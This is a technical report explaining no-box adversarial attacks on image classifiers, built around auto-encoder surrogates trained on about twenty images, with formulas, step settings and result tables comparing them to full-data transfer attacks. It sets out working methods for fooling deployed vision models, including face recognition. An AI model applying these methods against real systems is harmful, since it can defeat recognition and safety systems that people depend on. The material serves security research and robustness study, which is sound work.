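# No-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers with surrogates trained on a handful of images

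## What does a no-box attacker know, and what does it lack?

A no-box adversarial attack is an attempt to make an image classifier mislabel a picture when the attacker has had no contact with the classifier. The classifier is a program, today usually a deep neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "goldfish" or "school bus", often with a confidence score for every possible label. Its answers depend on millions of numerical weights. Developers train it by running many labelled images through it and adjusting the weights until most of its labels are correct. Most known attacks exploit something the developers control, whether the weights, the training images or the running system's answers. A no-box attacker has none of these, only the picture it wants to alter and perhaps a handful of similar ones.

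The owner of a classifier can defend it by keeping its weights and training data secret and by limiting how often outsiders query it. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) argues that these precautions are no longer adequate, because attacks built from twenty images or fewer sometimes did as well as attacks built from the victim's own training set. The strength of that claim depends on what the attacker is allowed to have and how success is measured, and papers differ on both.

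### Adversarial examples and the pixel budget

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. Let f be a classifier that gives an image x its correct label y, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε and for which f(x′) ≠ y. In most of this work, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖x′ − x‖∞, and ε is called the *budget*. Every pixel may change at once, but none by more than ε.

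An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong label counts as success and *targeted* if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, which is much harder to get. The main no-box experiments are untargeted.

Papers state budgets on two scales. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many programs rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues use budgets of 0.1 and 0.08 on the second scale, which are equivalent to 25.5/255 and 20.4/255. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, use 16/255 (about 0.063) as their default and 8/255 (about 0.031) as a harder case. Li and colleagues' larger budget is thus 1.6 times that default and 3.2 times the harder case. The difference matters because, even with four fully trained models to work from, Suya and colleagues' success rates could fall from close to 100% in easy settings to below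 60% at 8/255. The change may also be visible at 0.1, where Li and colleagues report artefacts somewhat like moiré patterns in their images.

### From a gradient to a perturbation

With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only that direction and moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

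x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

A linear classifier shows why the sign alone is enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If no value may move by more than ε, the largest possible change in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker achieves it by moving each value by the full ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Bose and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, where the optimal attack moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight. The small changes add up because an image has so many values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203, so if the average absolute weight were only 0.001 (an invented figure), an ε of 0.1 would shift the score by almost 27.

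Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide some distance away from it. The iterated version, I-FGSM, therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original, and between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. Under a pixel budget, projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same update but usually starts from a random point within the budget.

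Li and colleagues use a budget of 0.1, a step of 1/255 (about 0.0039) and 200 steps. With these settings, a pixel value of 0.500 with a positive gradient rises to 0.504 after one step and to 0.598 after 25 steps in the same direction. The next step would take it to 0.602, so clipping sets it to 0.600. It stays there until the gradient's sign changes, then moves back to 0.596. The permitted range from 0.400 to 0.600 is 51 steps wide, so 200 steps leave ample room for reversals. A pixel that starts at 0.950 can rise only to 1.000, the maximum pixel value. FGSM would have moved the first pixel from 0.500 to 0.600 in one step.

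### Surrogates and the kinds of access

All of this needs gradients, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights of the *victim model*, the classifier it wants to fool, can compute gradients on another model and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a *surrogate* as any model whose parameters the attacker can access and uses to generate adversarial examples. *Transfer* is the success of those examples against a different model. According to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how similar the two models are, especially near the boundaries between classes, and on whether the attack has found a general weakness or one specific to the surrogate. Fooling the surrogate is little evidence of transfer, since in their experiments success against the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately,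 even where success against the victim was still low.

What surrogate an attacker can obtain depends on its access, which runs roughly as follows, from most to least.

**The weights.** This is the *white-box* case. It sets the ceiling: Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, report that AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, brought seven ImageNet classifiers to 0.00% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. (ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs; the usual training set has 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories.)

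**Queries.** A *black-box* attacker can submit images and see the classifier's output, which may be a bare label, scores for the top few labels or scores for all of them. It can use these outputs to train a surrogate, or it can estimate the gradient directly by shifting each pixel value slightly up and down and comparing the scores. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that the direct estimate takes two evaluations per pixel value, or 536,406 for one full gradient of Inception-v3, a common ImageNet classifier. Their method therefore updates a small batch of values at a time.

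A no-box attacker lacks **the victim's training data**. An attacker with this data could train its own classifier, called a *full-data surrogate*, and would need no queries. Li and colleagues measure their attack against a full-data surrogate they call "Beyonder".

The attacker may download a **public pre-trained model**. The attacker then benefits from the training data even if it never handles any of the images, so Suya and colleagues classify such attacks by the data behind the model.

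An attacker with only twenty images has too few to train a useful classifier in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues instead train small auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then produce an image from the compressed code, and attack those.

An attacker may have nothing but the image it wants to alter. Some attacks of this kind overlay hand-drawn patterns on that image.

The order is only approximate, because an attacker with queries but no data is not clearly better or worse off than one with data but no queries. Suya and colleagues therefore treat query access, data quality and data quantity as separate dimensions.

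### One term, several attackers

The term "no-box" comes from Chen and colleagues, who noted that "black-box attack" can refer to a very challenging case in which the attacker has only benign images and their labels, knows nothing about the victim model and cannot query it. They called this the "no-box" setting and put no limit on the number of images. They mentioned it only in passing, observing that research on it mainly studied transfer from a network the attacker trains, and then turned to attacks with queries.

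Li and colleagues credit the term to that paper and add the limit. Their attacker may gather a small labelled set from the victim's problem domain, at most 20 images in the main experiments, including the image under attack. The attacker may not use large training sets or models that others have trained on them. Sun and colleagues also start from Chen and colleagues' description and expect the images to be few. They reason, sensibly, that an attacker with as many images as the victim's developers could train an equivalent model, so keeping the training set secret would be pointless. The number that counts as "few" varies, however, and their main experiments use 1,000 images, one for each category.

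Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*. They describe Li and colleagues' attack as no-box only "in a loose sense". For them, a no-box attack must be model-free, using neither the victim nor a pre-trained substitute, and data-free, with no dependence on the distribution of the training data. They argue that an attacker may be unable to obtain even a few images in security-sensitive applications. They also object that Li and colleagues must repeat the training for new images, but this adds computation without changing what the attacker knows.

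Other authors allow the attacker more. Bose and colleagues use "NoBox" as shorthand for "non-interactive blackBox". Their attacker cannot query the victim, but it knows a family of models that includes the victim, has a reference dataset similar to the victim's training data (for instance, drawn from the same distribution) and can train a representative classifier of its own. In *MF-CLIP*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) credit the no-box setting to Li and colleagues, but give the attacker extra images for fine-tuning and CLIP, a public model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They call the attack no-box because the attacker has no access to the victim's own training data.

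These are different attackers, and results for one do not carry over to another. Suya and colleagues list three attacks from this group, none of which involves queries, and classify them by the data the attacker has. They put Bose and colleagues' attack under ample data from the victim's distribution, Li and colleagues' under scarce data from the same distribution, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' under no relevant data.

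This report uses *no-box attack* much as Li and colleagues do. The attacker cannot query the victim and has no access to its weights, its training set or a model pre-trained on comparable data, but may use a few images. A *strict no-box attack* also uses no auxiliary images and no surrogate. Under these definitions, the attacks of Bose and colleagues and the CLIP attack are transfer attacks with more resources.

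### Two ways to count success

*Victim accuracy* is the share of attacked images that the victim still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The *success rate* is the share it mislabels. Subtracting victim accuracy from 100 gives a success rate that includes mistakes the victim would have made without the attack.

On the 5,000 images that Li and colleagues used, the eight victims averaged 87.55% accuracy before any attack, so an attacker who did nothing would score 12.45%. A fairer measure is the share of initially correct images that the victim mislabels under attack. Published averages give only a lower bound on this share, equal to one minus the ratio of attacked accuracy to clean accuracy. The true share may be higher because a few of the images labelled correctly under attack may have been mislabelled before.

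| Images and attack, budget 0.1 | Victim accuracy | 100 minus accuracy | Initially correct images lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, no attack | 87.55% | 12.45% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, ordinary classifier trained on 20 images as surrogate | 81.29% | 18.71% | 7.2% |
| Li and colleagues, best auto-encoder surrogate | 31.26% | 68.74% | 64.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, no attack | 66.99% | 33.01% | 0% |
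| Sun and colleagues, strongest attack from 1,000 images | 17.37% | 82.63% | 74.1% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. The correction is modest for a strong attack but changes the verdict on a weak one, since 18.71% looks like a partial success and the corrected 7.2% looks like very little. The images of Sun and colleagues are more problematic because the victims mislabel a third of them even without an attack, although they call it meaningless to attack images that the victim already gets wrong.

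One remedy is to test only images that every victim labels correctly before the attack, as Suya and colleagues do with 100 images and Zhang and colleagues with 10,000. The two measures then agree, but the natural baseline is still above zero. Square Attack, a query method, starts with random noise before it has received any answer. Suya and colleagues found that this first step already fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images.

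Comparisons between papers can mislead because the victims' accuracy before the attack differs. Sun and colleagues compare their average accuracy under attack, 17.37%, with 29.29% for "No-box", whose individual entries almost exactly match those of Li and colleagues. But the same seven victims started at 66.99% on Sun and colleagues' images and at 87.14% on Li and colleagues' images. As shares of the images initially classified correctly, the losses are at least 74.1% and 66.4%. The gap between these minimums is about eight points, compared with twelve in the raw accuracies. Zhang and colleagues report raising the no-box success rate from 68.74% to 98.13%. The lower figure is exactly 100% minus Li and colleagues' 31.26%, which suggests that they took it from a test that included images the victims already misclassified. Their own 98.13% counts only images that every victim had classified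 correctly.

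## How can an attack be built from twenty images?

Li and colleagues' best auto-encoder surrogate, trained on twenty images, lowered victim accuracy by about fifty points more than an ordinary classifier trained on the same number. The victims and the budget were also the same, so the gap must come from the type of network, its training task and the attack method. Their procedure trains an auto-encoder on the twenty images, uses its gradients to find a rough perturbation, and then strengthens that perturbation at a middle layer.

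### Why an ordinary classifier fails

Suppose the attacker wants to alter a photograph of a goldfish. The attacker collects nine more photographs of goldfish and ten of school buses, and trains a network to tell the two apart. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.61 when p is 0.01.

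A network with millions of weights can fit twenty labels almost at once. Li and colleagues trained two standard networks, VGG and ResNet, on sets of this size and saw the training loss fall quickly. But on new photographs of the same two classes, VGG averaged 68.49% accuracy and ResNet 63.65%, where guessing would give about 50%. Many accidental features, such as a patch of sky or a tint in one corner, separate twenty particular photographs, and the training loss falls just as far when the network relies on these as when it relies on a real feature of the class, such as the shape of a fish.

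Further training also makes the network more confident, including when it is wrong. If the network gives a new image's correct label a probability of 0.01, that image adds as much loss as six or seven images on which the network is undecided. The loss on new images can therefore rise even as accuracy on them improves.

Li and colleagues obtained these accuracies while using the usual remedies for memorisation. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. The researchers found that these remedies helped only to a limited extent.

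Memorisation weakens the attack because the attack follows the surrogate's gradient and so changes whatever the surrogate relies on. If the surrogate relies on a tint in one corner, the attack will change the tint, which will hardly affect a victim model trained on 1.2 million photographs.

### An auto-encoder and four training tasks

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier with a network that outputs an image. Earlier researchers had found that such networks could capture the internal statistics of a picture even when trained on that picture alone. An image is also a far more detailed target than a label, since a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels gives the network 196,608 values to match, while a two-class label has only two possible values.

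The network has an encoder, Enc, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, Dec, which turns the code into an image of the original size. Li and colleagues took the design from CycleGAN, a system that converts one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), CycleGAN's converting network begins with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Two more convolutional layers each halve the width and height. A series of residual blocks (pairs of layers whose output the network adds to their input) then processes the result, and two upsampling layers restore the original size. The network has six blocks for images of 128 by 128 pixels and nine for images of 256 by 256 or more.

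At the larger size, the code in the middle of this network is a 64 by 64 grid with 256 numbers at each position. That makes 1,048,576 numbers, more than five times as many as the image contains, so although the code is smaller than the image in width and height, it has ample room for a near-perfect copy.

Li and colleagues had twenty training images in total, while CycleGAN's horse and zebra converter had 939 of horses and 1,177 of zebras. They replaced CycleGAN's training objectives with their own and adjusted the weights with Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight, at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Training ran for at most 15,000 iterations and could stop earlier if performance levelled off.

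What the network learns depends on the output it has to produce. Li and colleagues compared four tasks.

**Plain reconstruction.** The network has to reproduce its input. Training minimises the squared difference between input and output, averaged over the n images:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th image, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all pixel values. The task needs no labels, but it also doesn't train the network to separate goldfish from buses. A network that copied every image perfectly would have zero loss even if its code didn't differ between the two classes in any useful way.

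**Undoing a rotation.** The network receives a turned image and has to output the upright one. If T is the operation that alters the image, the loss becomes:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ‖²

T turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so copying now works only at 0 degrees. To turn a bus upright, the network needs some internal signal of the bus's orientation, and the position of the wheels or the road is a better signal than the colour of any one pixel.

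**Undoing a jigsaw.** The loss is the same, but T now cuts the image into four equal tiles and shuffles them. The tiles can be arranged in 24 ways, including the original order.

The rotation and jigsaw tasks come from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from puzzles made from unlabelled images. Earlier networks predicted the angle of rotation or the order of the tiles, and so learned features useful for classification. Li and colleagues kept the puzzles but trained the network to output the restored image.

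**Prototypical reconstruction.** This task uses the labels. The attacker picks one goldfish photograph and one bus photograph at random from the twenty and calls them the *prototypes*, x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾. Whatever goldfish photograph goes in, the goldfish prototype should come out, and likewise for buses. With yᵢ = 0 for a goldfish and yᵢ = 1 for a bus, the loss is:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − yᵢ) ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽⁰⁾‖² + yᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽¹⁾‖² ]

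For each image, one of the two terms is zero. To bring the total loss close to zero, the network must map ten different goldfish photographs to one output and ten different bus photographs to another. It has to discard most of what distinguishes one goldfish photograph from the next but keep what distinguishes goldfish from buses. Memorising all twenty images would also bring the loss close to zero, so the task makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

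The attacker can add more decoders to the same encoder, each with its own pair of prototypes, so that the decoders must produce several targets from a single code. Li and colleagues used up to 20 decoders. Twenty pairs need 40 prototypes and the training set has only 20 images, so some images must appear in more than one pair.

The tasks differ widely in how well the resulting attacks transfer. These are Li and colleagues' averages over the eight ImageNet victims at a budget of 0.1:

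| Surrogate trained on 20 images | Required output | Labels used in training | Average victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | The label | Yes | 81.29% |
| Auto-encoder, plain reconstruction | The input image | No | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder, jigsaw | The image with its tiles in order | No | 46.04% |
| Auto-encoder, rotation | The upright image | No | 45.35% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypical, 1 decoder | One fixed image of the class | Yes | 33.94% |
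| Auto-encoder, prototypical, 20 decoders | 20 fixed images of the class | Yes | 31.26% |

Replacing the ordinary classifier with a plain auto-encoder lowers victim accuracy by 23.51 points, the largest single difference, even though the auto-encoder has no labels and does not need to distinguish the classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to less memorisation and a better model of small image patches. Training the auto-encoder to undo a rotation lowers accuracy by another 12.43 points, and replacing that task with prototypes lowers it by another 11.41. The prototype task uses labels, but so did the worst surrogate in the table, so labels help only in combination with the right task.

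### The prototypical model as a classifier

A prototypical auto-encoder outputs a picture, but the attacker can also use it to classify. It runs a new image through the network and checks which prototype the output resembles more. In symbols, the predicted class is the value of y that minimises

‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x⁽ʸ⁾‖

With K decoders, the attacker calculates this distance for each one and averages the K results before comparing the classes. If the average distance for a new photograph is 1.2 to the goldfish prototypes and 1.7 to the bus prototypes (invented figures), the prediction is "goldfish".

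Li and colleagues used this rule to compare the auto-encoder with the ordinary classifiers on photographs not used to train either. The models with several decoders averaged 73.12%, against 68.49% for VGG and 63.65% for ResNet. They also had a smaller gap between training and test performance. The loss still seemed to be falling when training stopped, so longer training might have raised the figure.

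An accuracy of 73.12% is still poor for a choice between two classes, and it is only 4.63 points above VGG's. The attacks built on the two kinds of surrogate differ by about fifty points in victim accuracy, a gap that better classification alone can hardly explain. The plain auto-encoder is further evidence of this, because it never learned to classify anything yet produces far better attacks than the ordinary classifier.

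The network design may partly explain the limited accuracy. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* reports success in changing colour and texture but little in changing shape, and suggests that the converting network's design may be responsible. Turning an arbitrary goldfish photograph into one particular goldfish photograph is an extreme change of shape, which could also explain why the loss had not settled after 15,000 iterations.

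### Giving an auto-encoder a loss to attack

Standard attacks raise the loss of a classifier, and an auto-encoder has no class probabilities from which to calculate one. Li and colleagues construct them from distances. Let z = Dec(Enc(x)) be the output for the image under attack. The *positive prototype*, a, is the image the network should output, such as the goldfish prototype for a goldfish photograph. The *negative prototypes*, b₁, b₂ and so on, come from the other class. The probability of the correct answer is then defined as

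p = exp(−λ‖z − a‖²) / [ exp(−λ‖z − a‖²) + Σⱼ exp(−λ‖z − bⱼ‖²) ]

and the adversarial loss is −log p. The constant λ controls how sharply the probability responds to distance, and Li and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. When z is close to a and far from every negative prototype, p is near 1 and the loss is near 0. The attack raises the loss by moving the output away from the positive prototype and towards the negative ones.

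An example with invented numbers and one negative prototype shows the scale. Before the attack, the squared distance from the output is 1.0 to the goldfish prototype and 3.0 to the bus prototype. Then

p = e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050) = 0.88

and the loss is 0.13. The attack changes the input until the squared distances are 2.5 and 1.5. Now

p = e⁻²·⁵ / (e⁻²·⁵ + e⁻¹·⁵) = 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.223) = 0.27

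and the loss is 1.31. The output is now closer to the bus prototype, so the surrogate would classify the goldfish as a bus. The crossing point is where the two distances are equal, with p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

With a single negative prototype b, some algebra makes the effect of this loss clearer. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential gives

−log p = log( 1 + exp( λ(‖z − a‖² − ‖z − b‖²) ) )

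so the loss depends only on the difference between the two squared distances. In the example, that difference goes from −2 to +1. Multiplying out the squares gives

‖z − a‖² − ‖z − b‖² = 2 z·(b − a) + ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The last two terms do not depend on the image under attack, so raising the loss means moving the output picture in one fixed direction, from the goldfish prototype towards the bus prototype. Changing λ scales the gradient without changing the sign of any entry. FGSM and its iterated version use only the signs, so setting λ = 1 is harmless with one negative prototype. With several, a larger λ gives more influence to the negative prototype closest to the output.

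The auto-encoders trained on plain reconstruction, rotations or jigsaws have no class prototypes. For the rotation and jigsaw models, Li and colleagues use the original image as the positive and again draw the negatives from the other class, so these attacks use class membership only to choose the negatives. For face verification, where systems usually compare faces by the angle between their numerical codes, the loss uses cosine similarity between the auto-encoder's internal features instead of squared distance between pictures.

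The attacker then runs 200 steps of ordinary I-FGSM as the first attack stage, backpropagating the adversarial loss through the decoder and encoder to the input pixels. The result is an adversarial example for the auto-encoder.

### Strengthening the perturbation at a middle layer

Li and colleagues use that image as a guide for a second stage, the intermediate-level attack (ILA), rather than sending it to the victim. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) designed ILA for fully trained classifiers in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, after observing that adversarial examples fit their surrogate too closely and work less well on other models.

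They argue that the direction found by I-FGSM is probably not the best one for fooling other models, but is a useful hint because it transfers far better than random noise. Larger perturbations also tend to work better. The pixel budget limits their size in the image, because a larger change would be more visible. No such limit applies to a middle layer, where two input changes of equal size can have very different effects. The attacker can therefore look for a perturbation that stays within the pixel budget but has a larger effect on the middle layer, in roughly the direction that I-FGSM found.

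Let x be the original image, x′ the result of I-FGSM and x″ the image that ILA is looking for. Li and colleagues apply ILA to the output of the encoder, so the guide is the change that I-FGSM made there, Enc(x′) − Enc(x). The second stage maximises

(Enc(x″) − Enc(x)) · (Enc(x′) − Enc(x))

while keeping every pixel value of x″ within ε of the original. The dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Because the guide is fixed, this is equivalent to maximising the *projection* of the new change onto it, which is how far the new change extends in the guide's direction. The attacker runs 100 steps, again using only the sign of the gradient and clipping after each step.

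In another invented example, the code has only two numbers, and I-FGSM changed them by 3 and 4, a change of length 5. A new perturbation that changes them by 8 and 5 has a dot product of 8 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 44 with the guide, and therefore a projection of 44/5 = 8.8. It points about 21 degrees away from the guide but extends much further along it, so ILA ranks it above the original. A change of −8 and 6 is longer still, at 10, but ILA would reject it because it lies at right angles to the guide and so has a projection of zero.

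Huang and colleagues measured the gain on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a fully trained ResNet18 as the surrogate. Twenty steps of I-FGSM reduced the accuracy of three other classifiers to 44.4%, 45.8% and 58.6%. Ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA reduced it to 27.5%, 27.7% and 35.8%. The attack became slightly weaker on the surrogate itself, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 7.6%, as expected, because the second stage no longer targets the surrogate's final output.

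According to Huang and colleagues, a middle layer works best because later layers have both advantages and a drawback. In later layers, the I-FGSM direction agrees better with a direction that fools several models at once. The rest of the network is also closer to linear there, so moving further along a straight line is more likely to cross the boundary between classes. But in the last few layers, the surrogate's boundary is straighter than that of other models, and transfer declines. To test this explanation, they inserted three extra layers near the end of ResNet18. Transfer from the late layers declined less when the extra layers were nonlinear than when they were purely linear, which is consistent with their explanation.

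Li and colleagues did not repeat this layer-by-layer analysis for the auto-encoder, which outputs an image and has no class boundary in the usual sense. The encoder's output is still a natural place to attack, because all the decoders share it and a change there can affect every reconstruction. The second stage also needs no gradients from the decoders, since its objective contains only the encoder.

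Later work improved on ILA itself. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) uses regression to estimate a better direction at the middle layer. In its tests at a budget of 16/255, the average success rate was 48.35% for I-FGSM alone and 88.65% with the best of the regression methods shown. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that the final perturbation inevitably drifts away from the guide, which can weaken the attack. They merge the two stages into one that optimizes for a good direction and a large effect at the same time. The experiments with twenty images predate both improvements, so they may understate what the same auto-encoders can do.

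### How much each part contributes

Li and colleagues varied the number of decoders and the attack stages in further experiments on ImageNet, all at a budget of 0.1. The figures are again averages over the eight victim models.

| Prototypical surrogate | Attack | Average victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 decoder | I-FGSM, then ILA | 33.94% |
| 5 decoders | I-FGSM, then ILA | 32.13% |
| 10 decoders | I-FGSM, then ILA | 31.50% |
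| 20 decoders | I-FGSM, then ILA | 31.26% |
| 20 decoders | ILA guided by a natural image | 32.47% |
| 20 decoders | PGD, then ILA | 29.82% |
| Number of decoders not given | TAP in place of ILA | 28.82% |

(The main text of the paper gives 32.05% for five decoders. The eight separate results in the supplement average 32.13%.)

Adding decoders brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from one decoder to five lowers victim accuracy by 1.81 points, from five to ten by 0.63, and from ten to twenty by only 0.24. Li and colleagues note that models with more decoders take longer to converge. A single decoder achieves most of the effect, and an attacker short of time would lose little by stopping at five.

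Even the total gain of 2.68 points is uncertain. A conference reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper complained that the main results had no error bars. Across repeated training and evaluation, the standard deviation for a single victim averaged 3.26 points with one decoder and 2.95 points with twenty, so two training runs can differ by more than the gain from the extra decoders. All eight victims were less accurate against the 20-decoder version than against the single-decoder one, which suggests the effect is real. But this is weaker evidence than eight independent tests, because every victim was tested on the same attacked images. The differences between training tasks are much larger than this variation, except for the 0.69-point difference between rotation and jigsaw.

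Using a natural image as the guide is more informative about where the attack gets its strength. The attacker skips the first stage, takes an ordinary photograph from the other class, say a bus, and uses the difference between its code and the goldfish's code as the guide for ILA. Victim accuracy is 32.47%, only 1.21 points higher than with 200 steps of I-FGSM. Li and colleagues argue that a natural image ignores the surrogate's local weaknesses, and they claim "obvious superiority" for their two-stage method. It did better on all eight victims, but by a small margin.

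The single-stage version also never uses the decoder after training. The guide and every gradient come from the encoder. An encoder trained on twenty photographs, plus one photograph of something else, is therefore enough to lower the victims' accuracy from 87.55% without an attack to 32.47%. The decoders and prototypes matter mainly because of how they shape the encoder during training.

PGD in the first stage does slightly better than I-FGSM, at 29.82%. Li and colleagues' version of PGD adds randomness at every step, and the figure is a mean over five runs. The standard deviations across these runs were only 0.06 to 0.16 points on the three victims with reported figures. They measure only the randomness of the attack, so they are not comparable with the variation of about three points between training runs.

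The strongest result in the table comes from replacing ILA with TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations). Another reviewer of Li and colleagues had asked how other transfer methods would perform in ILA's place, and the supplement reports the test with TAP. Huang and colleagues describe TAP as an attack that maximises the difference between the original and the altered image at all layers of the surrogate, without a guide. With prototypical surrogates, TAP reduced the victims' accuracy to 28.82%, 2.44 points lower than the standard combination of I-FGSM and ILA.

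This does not make TAP better in general. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by using TAP's result to guide ILA, with a fully trained Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.06. Adding ILA lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet victim from 21.5% to 16.3% and that of another from 26.0% to 21.7%. They had to reconstruct TAP because its code was not public. The same combination might strengthen the few-image attack, but Li and colleagues tested TAP only as a replacement.

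The supplement has no row for I-FGSM without a second stage, so readers can't tell how much ILA adds on an auto-encoder. Huang and colleagues got large gains from ILA on trained classifiers, but these may not carry over to auto-encoders.

But the attack stages matter much less than the surrogate. On the prototypical models with twenty decoders, the attacks tried differ by at most 2.65 points in the victims' accuracy, or 3.65 if TAP is included. When Li and colleagues used TAP on the ordinary classifier, which had memorised its twenty training images, the victims' accuracy was still 77.39%, 48.57 points higher than with a prototypical surrogate.

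### The recipe in other hands

Hurtik and Sochor (2026) later reused the idea on a larger scale in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*. They trained a prototypical auto-encoder of about 1.38 million weights to test whether strong image compression removes adversarial perturbations from photographs of faces. They trained the network to output the average image of each person, whereas Li and colleagues used one randomly chosen photograph per class. They also replaced the loss over prototype distances with an attack that directly shifts the encoder's code, and applied ILA at a layer inside the encoder.

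They measured success by comparing the codes that four face-recognition models produced for the original and altered photographs, where a similarity of 1 means that the two codes point in the same direction. Before any compression, the attack reduced the average similarity to 0.80 at a budget of 0.03, to 0.63 at 0.06 and to 0.40 at 0.10. The auto-encoder's training photographs included none of the people in the test photographs, so prototypical training can yield perturbations that work on images outside the training set. Li and colleagues could not show this because they always included the image under attack in training.

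However, the result provides little evidence about attacks built from a handful of images, because Hurtik and Sochor used 3,854 photographs of 400 people, about 190 times as many images as Li and colleagues used for each ImageNet surrogate. An attack that needs no training did almost as well in the same tests, with similarities of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.41.

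## How close do these attacks come to transfer from a fully trained model?

An attacker who is not limited to twenty images would normally download a fully trained classifier and attack that. Li and colleagues compared their auto-encoders with such a surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs as every victim model in the test. They conclude that their attack sometimes matches transfer from a fully trained model. Their results support this at a perturbation budget of 0.1 but less well at 0.08, and they used a weaker attack method on the full-data surrogate than on their own.

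### The ImageNet comparison

The test images were 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which developers keep apart from the training images, with ten photographs from each of 500 categories. The eight victims were VGG-19, Inception v3, ResNet-152, DenseNet, SENet, a wide ResNet (WRN), PNASNet and MobileNet v2. Before any attack they labelled 87.55% of the photographs correctly on average, ranging from 83.88% for MobileNet v2 to 90.36% for PNASNet. Under attack, their average accuracy fell to these levels:

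| Surrogate | Training images | Victim accuracy, budget 0.1 | Victim accuracy, budget 0.08 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% | 81.64% | 0.35 |
| Auto-encoder, plain reconstruction | 20 | 57.78% | 65.13% | 7.35 |
| Auto-encoder, jigsaw | 20 | 46.04% | 54.41% | 8.37 |
| Auto-encoder, rotation | 20 | 45.35% | 53.43% | 8.08 |
| Auto-encoder, prototypical, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.26% | 43.11% | 11.85 |
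| Full-data ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.26% | 39.24% | 2.98 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the victims were five points less accurate against the prototypical attack than against the full-data attack, but at 0.08 they were almost four points more accurate. Reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.08 raised the victims' accuracy about four times as much under the prototypical attack as under the full-data attack. If accuracy changed linearly between the two budgets, the attacks would be equally effective at about 0.089.

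The results for individual victims show the same reversal:

| Victim | Prototypical, 0.1 | Full-data, 0.1 | Prototypical, 0.08 | Full-data, 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 18.74% | 24.96% | 30.08% | 27.70% |
| Inception v3 | 33.68% | 51.12% | 45.74% | 53.58% |
| ResNet-152 | 34.72% | 30.30% | 47.28% | 33.74% |
| DenseNet | 26.06% | 27.12% | 37.66% | 30.58% |
| SENet | 42.36% | 43.78% | 54.42% | 46.70% |
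| WRN | 33.14% | 33.94% | 44.82% | 37.26% |
| PNASNet | 45.02% | 51.80% | 57.58% | 54.92% |
| MobileNet v2 | 16.34% | 27.02% | 27.32% | 29.42% |

The prototypical attack did better on seven of the eight victims at 0.1, but only on Inception v3 and MobileNet v2 at 0.08. At 0.1, it led by 17.44 points on Inception v3 and 10.68 on MobileNet v2, but by less than 1.5 points on DenseNet, SENet and WRN. Without Inception v3, its average lead falls from 5.00 points to 3.22.

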